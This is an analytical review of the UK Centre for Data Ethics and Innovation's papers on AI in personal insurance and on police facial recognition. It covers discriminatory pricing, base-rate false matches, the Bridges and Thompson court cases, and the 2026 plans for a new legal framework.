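Suppose, for example, that 100 drivers want insurance. Ninety of them cost an insurer £200 a year each in claims, and the other ten cost £2,000 each, for a total of £38,000. If the insurer can't tell the drivers apart, and we ignore its expenses and profit, it has to charge everyone £380. If it can tell them apart, it can charge the ninety £200 each and the ten £2,000 each. The total cost of claims stays the same, but the ninety each save £180 and the ten each pay £1,620 more.

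Competition makes the single price hard to keep. If a rival identifies half of the cheaper drivers and offers them £200, those drivers will leave. The first insurer then has 45 cheaper drivers and all ten expensive ones, and must charge each about £527 to cover its costs. That encourages more of the cheaper drivers to leave. This is why the Centre thought an insurer that held back alone would be at a strong disadvantage, and suggested that the government might have to help people who became too expensive to insure.

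Insurers argue that the ninety drivers who cost less to insure have been overpaying. Under separate prices, young people who drive safely and homeowners who have protected their houses against floods would pay less. The Centre took this argument seriously, but noted that some risks come from behaviour people can change and others from characteristics they can't. Separate prices are easier to defend if the ten expensive drivers speed than if they have a medical condition. The Centre also distinguished pricing by risk from charging people more because they are willing to pay it, regardless of the cost of their claims.

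Accurate pricing can also discriminate. The law forbids insurers from basing prices on sex or ethnicity, but an algorithm may use a postcode or an occupation that is closely linked to one of them. The Sun found that insurers gave higher quotes to drivers called Mohammed. In the United States, ProPublica found that people in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance on average than people in mostly white ones with similar accident costs, though its journalists could not confirm the reason. Some of these links are hard to avoid. Engine size, for instance, is related to sex but also affects repair costs.

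### Changing customers' behaviour

The third disputed practice was nudging, in which an insurer tries to change its customers' behaviour. Some life insurers offered discounts to people who went to the gym, and AI might one day recommend safer routes to drivers. The Centre worried that voluntary schemes would not stay voluntary. John Hancock, a large American life insurer, had added digital fitness tracking to all of its policies in 2018. Even where customers can refuse, they may lose a discount, and an insurer may suspect that they have something to hide.

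Insurers could answer that these schemes prevented harm and saved people money. One American company claimed that drivers could cut their premiums by up to 20% if they followed its feedback on acceleration and braking. The Centre cited a Capgemini survey as a sign that such schemes were popular with some customers, since 37% said they would share more data in return for help preventing risks. This survey result is weak support, because 63% did not say they would.

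### Proposed measures and their reception

The Centre's main practical proposal was that insurers should audit their data and algorithms for discrimination before, during and after use. This would be difficult because an insurer needs to know its customers' ethnicity to check whether a price depends on it indirectly. The Centre itself had reported that insurers avoided asking in case customers thought insurers would use the answer to discriminate, but it didn't explain how an audit could get around this.

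The other measures were easier to carry out:

- Insurers could check that the data they bought was accurate, unbiased and collected with people's knowledge, with help from an industry register of complaints about suppliers.
- They could replace long privacy notices with short statements of key facts.
- They could let customers take their risk profiles to a competitor.
- They could make a named board member responsible for the use of AI. In 2018 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, had found several firms that could not name anyone in charge of their pricing strategy.

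The Centre wanted insurers to use citizen juries and similar exercises to find out when people would accept nudging or the use of inferred data.

The Chartered Insurance Institute (CII), the industry's professional body, welcomed this. In Intelligent Insurer's *Chartered Insurance Institute seeks public's view on ethical issues in data gathering*, its managing director, Keith Richards, suggested surveys and citizen juries, and warned that algorithms are better at finding correlations than causes. If fraud were more common in poorer areas, he said, it would be simplistic to charge everybody on a modest income more. Haigh (2019) reported in *AI in insurance* that the CII also agreed that society should help decide which forms of discrimination are acceptable. The CII was not independent, however, since the Centre had consulted two of its staff and praised its digital code of ethics in the paper.

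Lawyers took more interest in the practical advice. In Out-Law News' *Insurers advised to build trust over use of AI* (2019), Luke Scanlon of the law firm Pinsent Masons called it useful guidance and told insurers to take note of the proposal for discrimination audits. Freshfields, another law firm, was more cautious about audits. It listed them among the things insurers should consider, but told insurers to review their data collection straight away. The firm also treated the paper as a hint that regulation was coming, which read too much into a briefing that made no formal recommendations.

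The Centre returned to the subject in February 2020 with a blog post, *Reflecting on the CDEI's Snapshot on AI & Personal Insurance*. It reported that insurers were, in private, increasingly keen to agree some ground rules. It cited as a precedent the industry's 2001 moratorium on using genetic test results in pricing, which later became a formal code. But it said meaningful engagement with the public was still missing, and wrote "your guess is as good as mine" about where people would draw the line.

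That was a slight exaggeration. A footnote in the Centre's paper cited a 2015 Deloitte survey in which 40% of customers said they would let a health insurer track their behaviour for a more accurate premium and 49% said they would not. The post described meetings with interested parties but announced no public events, although the Centre had held some for its review of online targeting.

The FCA later restricted one of the practices the Centre had identified. It was already studying home and motor insurance prices in 2019, and in January 2022 it banned insurers in those markets from charging customers more at renewal than they would charge an equivalent new customer. The ban limited insurers' ability to profit from people who don't shop around, but insurers could still price risk more finely, so the ten expensive drivers in the example could still face a bill of £2,000.

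## The paper on facial recognition

The Centre planned its paper on facial recognition for the summer of 2019 but did not publish it until 28 May 2020. By then the Metropolitan Police had moved from trials of live facial recognition to regular use. The paper explained clearly why a system with a low error rate can still pick out mostly the wrong people. But its reassurance about the law was based on a High Court ruling, and the Court of Appeal overturned important parts of that ruling in August 2020.

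The Centre spoke to 30 people for this paper, compared with six for the one on smart speakers. The 30 included people from the London and South Wales police, the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch, and Facewatch, a company that supplies facial recognition to shops.

### How a system recognises a face

Facial verification is one-to-one matching, such as when a phone checks whether a face matches its owner's or an airport gate checks a traveller against her passport. Facial identification is one-to-many matching, which checks a face against everyone in a database. When police do this in real time with people walking past a camera, it is called live facial recognition, and the database is called a watchlist.

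Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, crops the image around it and converts it into a template, an array of numbers representing the face's features and their positions. The software then compares that template with one or more others and gives each comparison a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. The score is otherwise hard to interpret, because companies often calculate it in their own way and keep the method secret.

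The user of the system has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. A low threshold produces more false positives, where the software matches the wrong person, while a high one produces more false negatives, where it misses somebody it should have matched. Facebook could set a low threshold for suggesting whom to tag in a photo, since a mistake did little harm. A bank should set a high one and accept that some customers will fail to get into their own accounts.

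In most identification systems, a human operator looks at each match before anyone acts on it. The Centre warned that operators vary in ability and training, and that people tend to be better at recognising faces from their own ethnic background.

### Why most matches can be wrong

The Centre pointed out that accuracy can mislead when matches are rare. If 99% of people are not on a watchlist, a system that never matches anybody is 99% accurate but misses everyone who is on it.

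A low false positive rate can mislead too. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 80% of the people on the list and wrongly matches one in 1,000 of everyone else. It will find four of the five but also wrongly match about ten of the other 9,995, so most of its matches will be wrong.

This happens because so few people in the crowd are on the list. If 50 were on it, the same system would produce 40 correct matches and about ten wrong ones. The police could also raise the threshold. If that cut the false positive rate to one in 10,000 and the detection rate to 60%, they would get three correct matches and one wrong one, but would miss two people on the list instead of one.

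The Centre said the Metropolitan Police had set up its system to wrongly match fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by, but warned that a substantial proportion of matches might still be wrong. Its results for London came from an independent review by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, and its results for South Wales came from South Wales Police.

| | London, 2018–19 | South Wales, 2019 |
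|---|---|---|
| Matches by the software | 42 | 96 |
| Rejected by the operator | 16 | 56 |
| Lost in the crowd or not stopped | 4 | 13 |
| Wrongly stopped | 14 | 4 |
| Correctly stopped | 8 | 23 |
| Share of stops that were correct | 8 of 22 (36%) | 23 of 27 (85%) |

The Centre did not work out the shares in the last row, which are the most useful numbers here. Most of the people the Met stopped were the wrong people, while South Wales Police usually stopped the right ones. One possible reason is that operators in South Wales rejected 58% of matches before anyone made a stop, compared with 38% in London. But both samples are small, and the Centre did not explain why the South Wales officers left 13 people alone. It also gave no figures for how many faces the cameras scanned or how many wanted people they missed, although it had just said that readers need to know both kinds of error to judge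 a system.

Several footnotes in the PDF version of CDEI's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) are in the wrong place, which makes the South Wales figures hard to check. The footnote attached to those figures cites guidance on the lawful basis for processing data. The one for the claim that the best systems perform about as well as professional examiners cites a news story about boarding gates in Minnesota.

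### Bias, privacy and power

According to the Centre, the best algorithms became 20 times better between 2014 and 2018. But most systems still had different error rates for different groups, and often performed worse on women and on Black and Asian people. The Centre thought unrepresentative training data might be partly responsible, noting that algorithms made in China showed no bias against East Asian people.

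The paper added that human identity checks can also be biased, so a fair assessment has to compare the software with the checks it replaces. It also said that an unbiased algorithm can have unequal effects. For example, if police put their cameras mainly in areas where many Black people live, Black people will face more of the mistaken stops, even if the software is equally accurate for everybody.

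The paper's privacy concerns began with how companies trained the software. IBM had used close to a million photos from the website Flickr, and a contractor for Google had paid Black people, including homeless people, $5 for images of their faces without telling them the purpose. Live cameras also scan everyone who passes, without their explicit consent and perhaps without their knowledge, though in most cases the operator keeps facial data only for people the software matches.

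The Centre also worried about how much power the technology could give its operators. It cited the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which had contrasted using a watchlist of a few terrorist suspects at a major event with routinely using a list of thousands of petty criminals. Cameras at demonstrations might put people off protesting. South Wales Police had used the technology at protests against an arms fair in Cardiff.

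The Centre concluded that identifying people carried more risk than verifying their identity, especially live and in public. This was sensible, but earlier in the paper the Centre had said that the two uses "present similar risks".

The Centre was less careful in assessing the benefits. The American airline Delta claimed that facial recognition cut nine minutes from boarding a plane with 270 passengers. The Centre multiplied this by Heathrow's 1,300 daily flights and suggested a saving of up to 195 hours a day. But about half of those flights are arrivals, which don't involve boarding at Heathrow, and many of the planes carry fewer than 270 people.

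### The Bridges case

The Centre disagreed with a committee of MPs that had complained of a "regulatory lacuna" around facial recognition. It wrote that, "contrary to popular belief", police use was "not unregulated", because existing laws on data protection, human rights, equality and surveillance cameras all applied to it.

To show that these laws were adequate, the Centre relied on a case that Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had brought against South Wales Police. (The Centre wrote that Liberty had taken the force to court, but Liberty was supporting Bridges.) According to the Court of Appeal's summary of the later judgment, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges)* (2020), the force used live facial recognition about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Its watchlists contained 400 to 800 people. Bridges was not on a watchlist, but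 he had been near the cameras twice, in central Cardiff and at the arms fair.

The High Court rejected his claim in September 2019. The Centre wrote that the case had "clarified" that there was "a clear and sufficient legal framework". It also said twice that the Court of Appeal would hear an appeal in June.

On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of Bridges's five grounds. It held that police had no clear guidance on where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, which left too much to officers' discretion. The force's data protection assessment was deficient because the force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as the Equality Act required.

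Bridges won only in part. The judges found no clear evidence that the software was biased. They also agreed with the High Court that using it on him had been proportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. South Wales Police accepted the judgment. The case was the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition in the world, according to Zalnieriute's *Burning Bridges*.

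The Centre reported the High Court's ruling correctly and could not have known in May how the appeal would end. But "clarified" was too strong a word for a ruling that a higher court was about to review. The claim that police use was "not unregulated" remains true in a narrow sense, because the Court of Appeal accepted that several laws and policies applied. However, the court rejected the more important claim that these were sufficient. The Centre had suggested that a national code might build on South Wales Police's internal guidance, which was part of what the court later found insufficient.

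The Centre said it expected police forces to be open about where they used live facial recognition, how they chose people for watchlists and who approved each use. It also supported minimum safeguards for every force. The Court of Appeal later found the rules on location and watchlists inadequate. The Centre had treated these as matters of transparency and consistency, but they also determined whether the police were acting lawfully.

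### Open questions and private companies

The Centre declined to give a final opinion on how the law should change. It left five questions for others:

- How should the public help decide whether and when to use facial recognition?
- Is there a case for a new law on police use?
- Should someone review and clarify the powers of the commissioners who oversee the technology?
- How should private use be regulated?
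- What role should industry play in regulating itself?

On the last of these, the paper gave Microsoft's technical standards and Amazon's guidance for police as examples of progress. Both companies went much further in June 2020, when they announced that they would stop selling the technology to police, at least temporarily.

Private use concerned the Centre because it was less regulated and the public knew less about it. The developer Argent had used facial recognition on its 67-acre site at King's Cross in London, with images supplied by the Met. Facewatch ran a shared watchlist for 15 well-known retailers and expected to have 5,000 cameras by 2022. No agreed rules covered whom a company could put on such a list. A company that scanned people without explicit consent had to show that this was necessary for reasons of "substantial public interest", but no court had tested what that meant.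 The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who promoted good practice among police and councils, had no official remit over businesses.

The Centre promised to look closely at private use "in the months ahead". It repeated the promise in a blog post, *Facial recognition technology* (2020), but seems never to have published the work. This was a loss, because the team had wanted to look beyond policing from the start. The ICO has since set out what it expects of companies in its guidance, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance*, which tells organisations to assess their need for the technology, their legal basis and the effect on people's rights for every deployment.

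### Reception and the updated PDF

The legal and trade press covered the paper briefly. SCL's *CDEI briefing paper on facial recognition technology* (2020) largely repeated the Centre's list of findings. Biometric Update's *Independent committee review of facial biometrics for UK government* (2020) put the call for police transparency in its headline.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute was more appreciative. In its summary, it called the paper's reassurances a "welcomed respite" in the debate, but added that there was a long way to go on removing bias and on new legislation. The Centre had interviewed Liberty and Big Brother Watch, but neither seems to have responded publicly. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, later examined joint use of the technology by police and companies, a subject on which the Centre had asked for more research.

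The institute's summary links to a version of the PDF with "UPDATED" in its file name. The Centre did not announce the changes, and the publication page shows no date except 28 May 2020. The web version still says that the Court of Appeal will hear the Bridges case in June, so a non-expert who reads it today will believe that the High Court's ruling stands.

### Police use since 2020

Police now use facial recognition far more widely than in 2020. All forces in England and Wales can search for a face in the Police National Database, according to *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. In November 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a trial in which 100 Met officers are using handheld devices to scan faces on the street.

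The Met has also begun to attach cameras to street furniture and monitor them remotely. It tested this in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. In June 2026 the Met announced it would put dozens of such cameras in central London by the end of the year. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, said in Foot's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (2026) that the force should pause until there was a law.

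The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) presents Croydon as a success. Some of the people arrested were wanted for rape and kidnap, and the Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office did not compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. It also gave no figure for false matches. Under the Met's 2020 limit of one in 1,000, a crowd of 470,000 could produce up to 470 false matches, though better software may have made the real number much lower.

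A false match in February 2024 led to another court case. Met officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge because the software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy of September 2024, arguing that it left officers too much discretion.

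Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their High Court case on 21 April 2026. According to the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the police policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also has detailed rules on watchlists and requires senior approval. The judges therefore distinguished it from the policy in *Bridges*.

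The ruling does not settle whether the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, because the claimants did not argue either point. The judges also said they were not deciding whether the technology was any good. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

### Tests for bias and a new law

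After Bridges, forces had to ask whether their software was biased. In November 2026 the Home Office said that the algorithm in the live facial recognition vans it funds had been independently tested, and that tests had shown a new algorithm for searching stored images to be highly accurate and free of bias. Police can start using the new algorithm in 2027 and may use older software until then. Critics have reason to keep asking about bias. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) cited an investigation published in December 2025, which reported that forces had lobbied to use biased technology. The Centre's point about where police put the cameras and whom they look for would still apply if the software were unbiased.

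Ministers have now answered the Centre's question about a new law. They held a consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, surveyed 3,920 adults and organised discussions with under-represented groups. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, promises legislation and a single oversight body that would take over the functions of existing ones. The body could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police would also get a legal code of practice, which the ICO requested in 2019. The Home Office's announcement called the current law a "vast patchwork", which is hard to reconcile with the Centre's assurance in 2020.

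Private companies would get a separate code. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page had argued that police and private operators in public places should follow consistent standards, and the government says it will try to keep the two regimes consistent. It is unclear how the government would enforce the private code. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised this question in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plans but also asked what tests of necessity and proportionality police would have to meet, and whether the new body would have enough money. He had also seen forces using live facial recognition in different ways, six years after the Centre asked for consistency.

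In mid-November the government had still not introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules. On 25 November MPs opened an inquiry into police technology. It will examine whether new tools are delivering the intended benefits, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Until Parliament passes the bill, police will continue to use facial recognition under existing laws and their own policies.
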